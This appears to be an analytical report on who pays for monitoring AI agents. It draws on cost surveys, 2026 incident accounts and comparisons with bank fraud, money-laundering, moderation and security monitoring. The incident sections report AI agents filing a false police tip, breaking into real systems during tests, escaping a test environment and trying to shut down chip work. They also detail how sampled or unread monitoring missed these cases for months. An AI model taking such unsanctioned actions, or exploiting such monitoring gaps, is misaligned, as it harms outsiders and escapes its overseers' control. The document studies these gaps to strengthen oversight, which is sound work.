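In Bain's survey, 77% of the finance leaders had faced unexpected costs from agents, and only 17% could automatically slow or stop an agent when it reached a spending limit, according to Randall's *Agentic AI is spending your clients' money* (2026). Even if the 150 respondents were a random sample of large companies, the 95% interval for the 17% figure would be roughly 12% to 24%. Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded its cost limits, according to *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), from the consulting firm Deloitte.

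These results fit poorly with a simple version of the economic theory, in which firms neglect only harm to others. Overspending costs the firm its own money, yet most firms can't stop it quickly. Only 10% of companies using or piloting agents captured nearly all of the related spending in their formal cost reports, and only 8% were very confident they could account for all use of agents. Some firms may monitor badly simply because agents are new and the firms haven't yet developed adequate controls. If so, monitoring could improve as they gain experience, at least for losses that show up in their own accounts.

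Most companies also pay for monitoring through reviewers' wages, which software revenue doesn't include. Randall reports that 87% of companies with agents in use require a person to review consequential actions or those above a risk or spending threshold. The survey's wording doesn't distinguish actions that could hurt a customer from those that are merely expensive. The survey also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the reviewers catch, and people caught very few in Anthropic's experiment. Companies may be spending a lot on reviewers' wages and getting little protection.

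### Why sellers' surveys lean one way

With 2,050 respondents, sampling error in Splunk's percentages would be only about two points. The choice of questions and respondents could easily affect the results more. People who run observability tools have a professional interest in calling them important. A seller also benefits from results that give customers reasons to buy, such as strong demand and a large unmet need. It can write questions likely to produce those results and publish only the most striking answers.

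Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which is based on usage data, gives failure rates for two months. In February, 5% of calls failed and 60% of the failures came from rate limits, so about 3% of all calls hit a limit. In March, 2% failed and just under a third of those failures came from rate limits, or about 0.7% of all calls. The share of calls hitting a limit therefore fell by more than three quarters in a month. Yet Datadog's press release of 21 April, *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits as Companies Rush to Scale* (2026), gave only the 5% and 60% figures, which were accurate for February but which a reader would take for the normal rate.

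The surveys are still useful despite this kind of bias. Splunk has no obvious commercial reason to report that over half of companies have no clear purpose for monitoring AI. Bain advises companies to set spending limits that take effect automatically, and its finding that few have them helps sell that advice, but Deloitte's separate survey points the same way. The surveys are much weaker evidence about harm monitoring, because most of their published questions concern cost, quality or general priorities. A better survey would ask what share of agent runs a company checks for harm to outsiders, who pays for the checks, and whether the company has reduced them in the past year.

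### Checking fewer runs

The most direct way to save money is to monitor less. Lacey said firms check so little of their traffic because using large models as judges is expensive, and Datadog's prices give firms a similar incentive to check less.

Datadog doesn't charge a separate fee for evaluations, but if an evaluation calls a model, that call counts toward the bill. In the 20-call example, having a model read each finished trace once would add one call and raise the bill by 5%, while having it check every call separately would double the bill. These charges are in addition to the cost of running the evaluating model.

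A 10% sample is enough to measure average delay or answer quality, but not to catch rare harm. Showing that firms sample to cut costs at the expense of safety therefore requires evidence that they sample their harm checks, and figures on sampling rarely separate those from other checks.

Time pressure may have a larger effect than software prices. *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?*, in FM magazine, reports that more than 90% of senior finance leaders in the Avalara survey felt moderate to significant career pressure to show a return on agents. Most also said their workplaces often put speed before governance and accountability. Avalara benefits when finance departments worry about these problems, but the finding fits software analyst David Menninger's comments in *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026). He said that for many companies, the largest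 governance cost has been adding controls to AI systems they had already built.

If Menninger is right, some companies end up paying more because they put off monitoring. Delay can still make sense for a manager who needs to show results this quarter, particularly if somebody else will pay for the repairs. It can also be reasonable for a trial that may never go into wider use.

### Contracts under which the developer keeps no data

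Some business customers have contracts that require the developer to delete their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them, which companies usually call zero data retention. A law firm or a hospital may want this to protect its clients or patients, so such a contract isn't evidence that anyone is trying to save money on monitoring.

It limits what the developer can monitor, but a probe can still run while the model produces its answer, because the probe doesn't need a stored copy. A screen that blocks text about weapons can work the same way. The developer may even see most of a long run at once, since each call usually includes the whole history.

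But the developer can't go back and read the run after a complaint. It also can't compare this month's requests with last month's, or notice that several customers received the same forged passport, unless the contract lets it keep some record. It is then up to the deployer to keep traces. An investigator might lose very little if the bank keeps its own traces for six months, but if it uses Datadog's standard 15 days, the evidence could be gone from both places before anyone knows something went wrong.

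This arrangement would support the cost-cutting view if deployers chose it and kept no traces themselves, or if developers promoted it to avoid paying for monitoring. It would fit the funding view if customers who wanted privacy paid for equally good monitoring inside their own systems.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. When a company runs such a model on its own machines, the developer cannot see or screen the traffic, so the developer has no running costs for monitoring that use.

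Few legitimate businesses would choose an open-weight model just to avoid paying for monitoring. Anthropic's weapons screens add only about 1% to the cost of running one of its expensive models, so avoiding that charge would save a customer very little. Lower prices, privacy and control over the software are better reasons to switch. False alarms could also be a reason. If a rented model keeps refusing a security company's harmless questions, the company may lose more from the refusals than from its share of the screening costs. Developers could make their screens less sensitive to avoid losing such customers.

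A deployer that runs an open-weight model has access to the model's internals, so it can also monitor the model with its own probes, which a customer of a closed model can't do. It still has to find examples of harmful requests, then train and test the probes, and a small firm may decide to do without probes.

The gap is most serious when users want the model to do something harmful. Someone who plans to use an agent for fraud has no reason to pay for a monitor that would report them, and an open-weight model doesn't force them to have one. A company that hosts the model could still screen the traffic, but not if the fraudster runs the model on their own hardware. The funding view doesn't help much here, because the victims aren't customers of anyone who could monitor the model.

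### Computing power that developers could sell

When a developer has more demand than it can serve, the cost of monitoring includes the revenue the same capacity could have earned from customers, as well as the electricity and chips.

Suppose a developer could sell $10 billion of model use a year if all its chips served customers. A monitor that adds 1% to the computing needed for each answer would reduce those sales by about $100 million. One that adds 23.7%, as Anthropic's first weapons screens did, would reduce them by about $1.9 billion. Losing sales gives developers a strong reason to make monitors more efficient, as Anthropic did, but also a reason to go without a monitor if they can't reduce the computing it needs.

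The 8.4 million calls that exceeded a limit in March suggest that capacity is sometimes tight. Providers may still have had chips to spare, because a customer can exceed its own quota before the provider runs out. The sharp fall in failures after February also suggests that the pressure on capacity varies a lot. A developer might therefore be most tempted to reduce monitoring when traffic peaks and there is the most to monitor. Average coverage for the year could hide such a reduction, so developers would need to publish coverage for their busiest periods too.

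Anthropic chose to make auto mode's checks free and use them more, even though it can't sell the tokens they use. This is evidence against the simplest form of this argument, but auto mode helps Anthropic sell long agent runs. Reading finished traces for signs that an agent had treated outsiders badly would use the same chips without bringing in any sales.

### Monitoring as a share of AI spending

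Monitoring everything in a single well-run deployment would add roughly 1% to 17% to the agents' running cost. In the earlier example, where each run cost a dollar, monitoring added between 1.3% and 14%, and Datadog's list price would add another 3.2 percentage points. A firm with much cheaper runs could spend a higher share.

The share for the whole economy depends on how much AI use gets this kind of monitoring. At those rates, the average would be between 0.1% and 1.7% if firms monitored a tenth of AI use, measured by cost, and between 1% and 17% if they monitored all of it. The overall range is too wide to tell whether spending on monitoring is keeping pace with use.

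Slater-Robins judges that AI governance as a whole probably costs companies less than tokens and licences do. Governance includes approvals, documentation and legal work as well as monitoring, so this would put monitoring below half of AI spending, but that limit is too high to narrow the range much.

Better estimates would need figures that companies mostly don't separate in their accounts. Part of a developer's monitoring cost is for computing power that it also uses to serve customers. A deployer's cost includes reviewers' wages and a share of an observability contract that covers all its software. Few deployers know even their total spending on agents.

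Three disclosures would make it much clearer who pays for monitoring. Developers could publish the share of their computing power they use to monitor customers' traffic, observability companies could report their revenue from agent monitoring separately, and deployers could record how many hours their staff spend reviewing agents' actions. To show who pays to protect outsiders, all three groups would also have to report checks for harm separately from checks for faults and cost.

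## Who noticed past incidents, and how late

Incidents can reveal what accounts and surveys leave out, such as which harms a firm's monitoring missed and what the firm paid for afterwards. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the developer had a record of its agent's actions but was slow to read it, and the people affected hadn't noticed anything.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an automated process at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's form as if it might have information about one of them. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia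 police* (2026).

The police knew nothing about it until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The site's spam filter had therefore blocked the tip ten weeks before the developer noticed. The department still called the delay "unacceptable", which seems fair, because detectives could have spent weeks on the tip if the filter had let it through.

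Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of case alongside others in which Claude ran commands on a server or reached data that its owner had restricted. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders mostly can't check this because it didn't name the organisations, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police, who did speak publicly, found no sign of a breach.

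Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

### Break-ins during security tests

OpenAI might have had time to stop the Hugging Face break-in, also in July. It later estimated that its expanded monitoring could have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face.

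Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its security test transcripts. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had gained access to real systems in three incidents. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a test environment built by an outside partner had been open to the internet by mistake.

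Fortune (2026) reports that software Claude had put online ended up on 15 real systems and gave Claude a security company's credentials. In another incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise. According to Fortune, none of the affected organisations had noticed, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them. Axios reports this only of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached. The sample is tiny, but it doesn't support the idea that victims will raise the alarm.

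Anthropic's search also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found that set in August while collecting records for METR. It contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

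Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. At the ten cents per trace assumed in the earlier cost example, that reading would have cost about $920,000, compared with $48 million for reading every transcript. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

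This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a monitor. Even if Anthropic had designed the search without knowing about them, a monitor that misses half of all such incidents would have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. Anthropic also says Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, so these traces were probably easier to judge than those of a model that hid its actions.

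In a separate case, the tester, a government body called the UK AI Security Institute, noticed the problem. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%). Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. But when harm is this common, a large share of alerts will be real, so checking every action as it happens is easy to justify.

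### Why detection took so long

Delays can have three causes, and fixing each one takes a different kind of spending. If the firm has no record of the incident, it needs to connect more systems to its logs and keep the logs longer. If it has records but nobody reads them, it needs model monitors. If people respond slowly to an alert, it needs on-call staff and clear rules about whom to tell.

| Case | Time before detection or response | Main weakness |
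|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in during a test, January 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Unread records, then an incomplete search |
| Anthropic: false police tip, July 2026 | 72 days, plus 9 to tell the police | Unread records, then slow follow-up |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | An alert was possible more than 30 hours before the agents reached their target | Evaluation outside effective monitoring |
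| Meta: internal data exposed, March 2026 | 2 hours of exposure | No check blocked the action |
| OpenAI: agent reached the internet, September 2026 | 15 minutes, plus 3 for a person to start reviewing | Escape not prevented, but quickly detected |
| Anthropic: attempt to shut down work on hundreds of chips | None, because auto mode blocked it | None |

Anthropic found the two cases with the longest delays in records it already had, so missing logs don't explain those delays. Reading the records probably wouldn't have been expensive. At ten cents per transcript, a model could have read all 141,000 transcripts in the first search for about $14,000. Security tests can produce very long transcripts, but even at a dollar each, reading them all would have cost $141,000. Anthropic would also have had to read other evaluations, since it didn't know in advance which ones had internet access.

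Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the gap. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The post doesn't give the size of the sample. If it was 10%, the chance that it included even one of the four break-ins was

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Human follow-up accounts for less of the delay in the police case than detection does. If a monitor had read the trace within a day and staff had still taken nine days to report it, the police would have heard after about ten days instead of 81. If Anthropic had kept its old monitoring but reported the tip the day after finding it, the police would have heard after 73 days. A nine-day follow-up could matter more in other cases, such as when the false information has already reached a detective.

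People can also mishandle warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The warnings were about flawed training environments, the sets of tasks on which it trains its models, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. More automatic monitoring wouldn't fix this, because the monitor had already flagged the problem.

The Meta incident, in which an agent exposed internal data for two hours, was much shorter, but monitoring after the action would have helped less. As with the bank's leaked credit file, even an alert within 15 minutes could have come too late, so a firm has to pay to narrow the agent's access or to check its actions before they take effect.

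### Harm that monitors stopped first

Auto mode prevented damage in the three cases that Anthropic describes from its own offices, including the attempt to stop work on hundreds of AI chips. But someone would probably have noticed the idle chips within hours, because researchers would have been waiting for their results, so the monitor may have saved the company a few hours of work and the trouble of restarting it. A false tip on a stranger's website interrupts nobody's work at Anthropic and could stay hidden indefinitely. Monitoring therefore prevents more harm in cases like the tip, even though the company has a clearer financial reason to pay for it in cases like the chips.

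OpenAI's September case falls between the two. Its monitor didn't stop the agent from reaching the internet, but a person was reviewing the case 18 minutes later. That was much faster than in July, though one escape may have been easier to detect than the other.

### What firms paid for afterwards

The summer's incidents led Anthropic to pay for more monitoring. It built a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still on hold until they had a manual review or a better classifier.

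OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after July, and in 2026 it paused an internal deployment while it built safeguards. Such a pause is expensive. Suppose an agent saves 1,000 engineers 5% of their working day, and each engineer costs $800 a day. Each day without the agent then costs the firm $40,000. A monitor that lets the firm resume 20 working days sooner is worth about $800,000. This gives the firm a commercial motive for monitoring, but only if managers refuse to resume without a monitor.

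Turning off internet access is a cheaper response, at least at first. The UK institute also no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests. Without it, the tests are less realistic, and developers learn less about what an agent would do on the live web. Anthropic's promise to keep access off until its monitoring works gives the company a reason to improve the monitoring, but outsiders have no agreed standard for deciding when it works.

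Some of the biggest spending came before the July incidents. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen security because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year and the work took two and a half months, the engineers cost about $6 million in total. Only part of this went to monitoring, and delaying the features may have cost more than the engineers did.

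Much of that work protected Anthropic's own systems, model weights and customer data. The company writes that what it missed "was evaluations", especially third-party evaluations, where the damage was to strangers. This is roughly what the economic theory predicts. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic believed these tests were sealed off from the internet and so couldn't hurt anyone. Both explanations could be true, since a firm has less reason to double-check a belief when a mistake would harm someone else.

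Growth had also strained Anthropic's checks on training, and by spring it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process and found problems in over 10% of the environments. The cost-cutting view correctly predicts that checks fall behind as activity grows, but it doesn't easily explain why a company in a close race would freeze changes for a month to catch up.

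Part of the new cost falls on Anthropic's partners. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed, monitor each run continuously and end any run that goes outside its limits. A small testing firm will find that expense harder to afford than Anthropic would. It is still sensible to monitor the tests where they run, and Anthropic could pay for this through the testing contract.

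Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed some releases or paused some training after the incidents, but that neither was stopping. The new spending was also aimed closely at the kind of failure that had just happened. Anthropic found the police tip four weeks after it announced wider monitoring, possibly because that monitoring covered advanced models and Haiku 4.5, a small model, wasn't among them. The search of 481 million transcripts may not have helped either, since it targeted incidents as serious as a break-in.

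### Incidents that nobody reports

The public sees an incident only if someone notices it and someone publishes it. Suppose a firm's agents cause 100 incidents that hurt the firm and 100 that hurt outsiders. The firm notices 80 of the first kind and publishes a tenth of those, which makes eight reports. It notices ten of the second kind and publishes half, which makes five. The firm has missed 20 incidents that hurt itself and 90 that hurt outsiders, but someone who reads only the published reports might conclude that outsiders were slightly safer than the firm.

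Published detection times are also too short on average, because the slowest cases haven't surfaced yet. Suppose that each month there is one incident that a monitor catches within a day and another that takes seven months to find. At the end of December, a list of incidents since the start of July would include all six fast ones and none of the slow ones. The January break-in became public in September, so a similar one from this October might not become public until next June.

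Reports of prevented harm have a different bias, because Anthropic sells the product that auto mode makes more useful and chose which blocked actions to describe. Its three examples show that the monitor can work, but not how many similar actions it let through. Anthropic's reports of its own failures deserve more trust because they embarrassed the company, but it still chose which cases to include and rated their severity itself.

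The published cases also come almost entirely from developers' own testing and internal use. A bank whose agent leaked a customer's file might settle the matter privately or never find out, so the lack of similar reports from deployers is very weak evidence that their agents behave better.

The funding view would gain support if firms usually noticed harm to outsiders before the outsiders did. In the police case and the break-ins that Anthropic found, the company noticed first, but only because the outsiders hadn't noticed. Anthropic also started looking for the first three break-ins only after a rival's disclosure, and found the fourth only through an outside review. These cases support the view much less than they would have if a monitor had detected the harm on its own.

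A standard method from wildlife counting could give a rough idea of how many incidents everyone has missed. It needs two independent ways of finding them. If a firm's monitors find *n*₁ incidents, outsiders report *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

If monitors found 20 incidents, outsiders reported 10 and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 50. The lists contain 26 different incidents, so about 24 would be undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, because obvious incidents tend to appear on both lists. The method fails if outsiders report nothing, as in the police case and the break-ins that Anthropic found. A firm could get a usable second list by giving independent reviewers a random sample of its traces, as long as they don't use the same monitor to read them.

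## Industries that already pay for monitoring

Economic theory predicts that firms will monitor well for losses they bear themselves and poorly for harm to others. Banks, online platforms and corporate security teams have paid for monitoring for many years, so researchers can use their records to test this prediction without relying on what AI companies choose to publish.

### Payment-card fraud

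When a customer pays by card, the shop's request goes to the bank that issued the card, which has a moment to approve or refuse it. Software scores the payment for fraud risk using details such as the amount, the place and the customer's past spending. Every purchase needs the bank's approval, so the software checks nearly all of them. If a thief made the purchase, the bank or the shop usually bears most of the loss.

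The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts card fraud losses in 2025 at £595 million and prevented card fraud at £1.33 billion. The industry therefore stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value, up from 61% in 2016. Over the same period, losses fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. The number of cases doubled to 3.8 million, while the average loss fell from £339 to £158. The report gives no false-alarm rate, so banks may have achieved some of this improvement by refusing more legitimate purchases.

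The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* covers 166 large US debit card issuers, which found fraud in 0.108% of purchases. They spent 2.8 cents per purchase on fraud prevention and lost 2.4 cents per purchase to fraud. Across their 64 billion purchases, prevention cost about $1.8 billion a year. The true cost is higher because the Federal Reserve counts the software that scores each payment as a processing cost.

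These banks kept paying for fraud prevention after regulation limited their fee income. In late 2011, a federal rule capped the fee large banks could collect from merchants at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. The banks cut customer rewards. Their total cost per purchase fell from 16.9 cents in 2011 to 12.7 cents in 2023, but their spending on fraud prevention rose. The rule lets a bank collect one more cent if it meets fraud-prevention standards, and nearly three quarters of the issuers spend more than that. This is good evidence for the funding view, at least for losses that the payer shares.

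The figures on who lost money are less flattering to the banks:

| Fraud losses per $10,000 spent on US debit cards | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing banks | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

The banks' own losses barely changed, while everyone else's quadrupled. The theory predicts this, but the growth of online shopping explains much of the increase in merchants' losses. Online, phone and mail-order purchases grew from about a tenth of the total in 2009 to a third in 2023, and merchants bear 65% of the fraud losses on them. Merchants also run their own checks, which the Federal Reserve doesn't count.

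Mass Market Retailers reports that merchants complain about still paying the 0.05% charge, which is meant to cover banks' expected fraud losses, even though the banks' share of losses has halved. The charge now almost equals the banks' losses, so merchants in effect reimburse the average bank. A bank still has a reason to monitor for fraud, because it receives the same charge however much fraud it prevents and keeps whatever it saves.

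An industry that bears more of its fraud losses doesn't necessarily reduce them. Payment Expert (2025) reports that users in the EU bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024 and about 85% of bank-transfer fraud losses. Yet card fraud losses grew by 29% that year, while bank-transfer fraud losses grew by 16%, according to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator.

In late 2024, a UK regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money. Banks repaid 88% of the eligible losses in the first year, but losses from these scams still rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Some of the scams counted in 2025 had begun before the rule took effect, because victims can take years to realise that an investment was fake.

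Making a firm pay for harm does little if the firm can't recognise the harm, and the banks did better against scams they could detect. Some scams divert a genuine payment, such as a house deposit, to a criminal's account, and a bank can catch these by checking whether the name matches the account. Losses from these scams fell by about 13% in 2025, continuing a decline that began before the rule. When a customer believes in a fake investment, seller or romance, the bank sees only a payment that the customer wants to make. Losses from scams of this kind rose by 35%.

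UK Finance wants online platforms and phone companies, where 83% of these scams begin, to share the cost. The banks it represents have a financial interest in this, but the platforms do see the fraudulent adverts before any bank sees a payment. When the industry shared intelligence with one major platform, that platform's detection of such adverts improved by 30%.

UK banks also share intelligence on stolen cards and jointly fund a police unit, which UK Finance credits with preventing £273 million of theft in 2025. These arrangements fit the prediction that joint bodies, rather than single firms, will look for patterns across firms.

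### Money laundering

Banks also have to look for customers who use their accounts to hide the proceeds of crime. A bank seldom loses money from this and may earn fees from it, while the crimes harm other people, so the law requires banks to pay for the monitoring. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, traces the duty to a 1970 act. Congress made anti-money-laundering programmes mandatory in 2001.

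The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a bank lobby group, found that 19 US banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work in 2017 and spent about $2.4 billion on it. That is more than the 166 debit-card issuers spent on fraud prevention in 2023, although the laundering rules cover many more products than debit cards. The 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 96% of alerts led to no report.

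At the median bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, one alert in 625 led to a follow-up, and the $2.4 billion works out to about $94,000 per follow-up. That overstates the cost of each follow-up, because the money also paid for customer checks and 5.2 million reports of large cash transactions.

The 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the FBI linked between 16% and 40% of its investigations to bank reports in fiscal 2024, depending on the crime. Over 87% of the cases that the tax authority's investigators recommended for prosecution had a related filing. However, financial institutions file about 25 million reports a year, mostly about large cash transactions, so many suspects would have a filing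 even if it played no part in the case.

Nobody knows what share of criminal money these checks catch, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Banks can count their staff, alerts and reports, so officials have tended to judge them on those. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, the Treasury now says the system too often measures success by the volume of paperwork. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rules that would focus on whether a bank's programme works.

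Banks also have a reason to report too much, because missing a launderer risks a fine, while a useless report mainly wastes an investigator's time. A second lobby-group survey found that banks spend over 21 hours on each report, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, though the regulator had estimated about two. AI agents could remove most of that work, which is the main limit on filing. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects agents to produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones.

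Banks file some reports because a transaction exceeds a fixed dollar limit, rather than because it looks suspicious. They must generally report cash deposits above $10,000. According to an analysis cited by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, doubling the limits would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

Legal requirements also didn't stop TD Bank from saving money on monitoring. Its executives enforced a budget rule, the "flat cost paradigm", that applied to anti-money-laundering work too (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The bank added no new scenarios to its monitoring software from 2014 through 2022. It also deliberately left whole types of payment out of automatic monitoring, including most cheques. According to the US Department of Justice, 92% of its transaction volume went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads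 guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* puts the value of those transactions at $18.3 trillion.

Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank's accounts, according to Rev's transcript of the attorney general's announcement, *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*. That is about $37 in every $1 million that went unmonitored. The known laundering was serious, but finding it would have required searching an enormous volume of ordinary payments.

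TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion in penalties. Suppose that neglecting its monitoring had saved it $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in all. A penalty of that size would have deterred the bank only if it had expected at least a 32% chance of getting caught. A regulator that required banks to report their monitoring coverage, and checked the figure, could have found the gap in TD Bank's monitoring years earlier.

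### Content moderation

Online platforms pay for their own moderation, which removes posts that break the law or the platform's rules. A platform loses money if harmful posts drive away users or advertisers, but much of the harm falls on others, such as the victims of scam adverts.

Large platforms began cutting moderation staff in 2022. Their reports under the EU's Digital Services Act show some of what has happened since. The European Commission notes that the formats varied widely until the first harmonised reports in February 2026. This makes it hard to track staffing across the industry back to 2022.

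TikTok cut its human moderators for the EU by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). The number of users grew by 9 million in that half-year. If a moderator costs €40,000 a year, the cut saves about €105 million annually.

Moderation didn't necessarily get worse when the staff shrank. Automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, and software may well handle routine cases better than tired people do, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests. But removal counts don't measure how many harmful posts the software leaves up.

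Users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, the European Commission reports. Independent bodies have overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, though they had reviewed only about 1,800 cases. People mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so these rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong across all their decisions. If a platform gets 24 of 1,000 decisions wrong and receives 80 appeals, including one for each mistake, it should reverse 30% of the appealed decisions, even though only 2.4% of all its decisions were wrong.

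The appeals figures also cover only wrongful removals. A user whose post is removed has a reason to complain and now has a legal right to do so, but someone who loses money through a scam advert may never connect the loss to a moderation failure. A platform could therefore improve its appeals figures by removing less content.

Meta reduced the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% in 2025, according to a study by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited in a document from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science. The document attributes the reduction to changes in Meta's policies, so it may reflect a different view of what to allow as well as a wish to save money. The EU's Digital Services Act made the reduction easier to see but didn't prevent it. Without a measure of the harm that remains, outsiders can't tell whether Meta is making fewer mistakes or catching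 less harm.

### Computer security

A company hit by a cyberattack bears much of the damage, although its customers and business partners often suffer too. Companies pay for their own monitoring, and many spend more after a breach or when an insurer asks for it. Srikumar and Nguyen assert that monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance. They give no figures, but repairs under pressure are usually expensive.

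The volume of network traffic forced operators early on to limit what they recorded. A fast link can carry over 10 million packets, the small pieces into which computers split data, every second. Operators therefore keep summaries instead of storing every packet. In NetFlow, a widely used system, a router groups packets that have the same sender, receiver and type of connection, and records when the connection took place and how much data it carried. On busy links, the router builds the summaries from a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000.

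If a router samples one packet in *N*, the chance that it notices a connection of *k* packets is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*.

If a network samples one packet in 1,000, a flood of a million packets leaves about 1,000 in the sample, enough to estimate the flood's size to within about 6%. The theft of a one-megabyte file, or roughly 700 packets, has a 50% chance of appearing in the sample at all, and a ten-packet login with a stolen password has a 1% chance. Sampling therefore works for large or repeated attacks, and security teams use other records, such as login records, to catch the rest. A harmful action by an AI agent is usually closer in size to the stolen-password login than to the flood.

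Collecting less data hasn't solved the problem of reviewing it. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. A vendor sponsored the paper, but this arithmetic is correct. The earlier cost example for AI agents had almost the same caseload and needed 95 reviewers. Security teams evidently don't hire that many analysts, because two thirds of teams can't keep up and nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

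Surveys consistently find that false alarms are a heavy burden, but their estimates differ widely. The SANS Institute paper reports that analysts spend 80% to 90% of their time on them. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) puts the figure at 14.1 hours a week, about a third of one person's working time, or less if it refers to a whole team. The problem also seems to be growing. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) suggests that companies have widened their coverage without making their alerts more precise.

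Managers and analysts also disagree about staffing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that in a 2026 survey, 59% of security leaders said management pays close attention to hiring and retention, but only about a third of practitioners agreed. If the people who set budgets think staffing is under control, they have little reason to spend more on it.

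AI may reduce the overload. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft AI system that looks for attack steps other tools have missed. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct, far better than the rates analysts complain about. But the system examines incidents already under investigation, where real attacks are much more common than in ordinary traffic, and customers can't grade the attacks it misses. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of security teams use some form of AI, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow.

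### When monitoring lasts and works

| | Card fraud | Money laundering | Content moderation | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Banks, merchants and some cardholders | Mostly society | Mostly users and outsiders | The attacked firm and its customers |
| Who pays for monitoring | Banks and merchants | Banks, because the law requires it | Platforms | Each firm |
| Scale | At least 2.8 cents per US debit purchase | $2.4 billion at 19 US banks in 2017 | 3,738 TikTok moderators for the EU | About 94 analysts to review 4,500 alerts a day |
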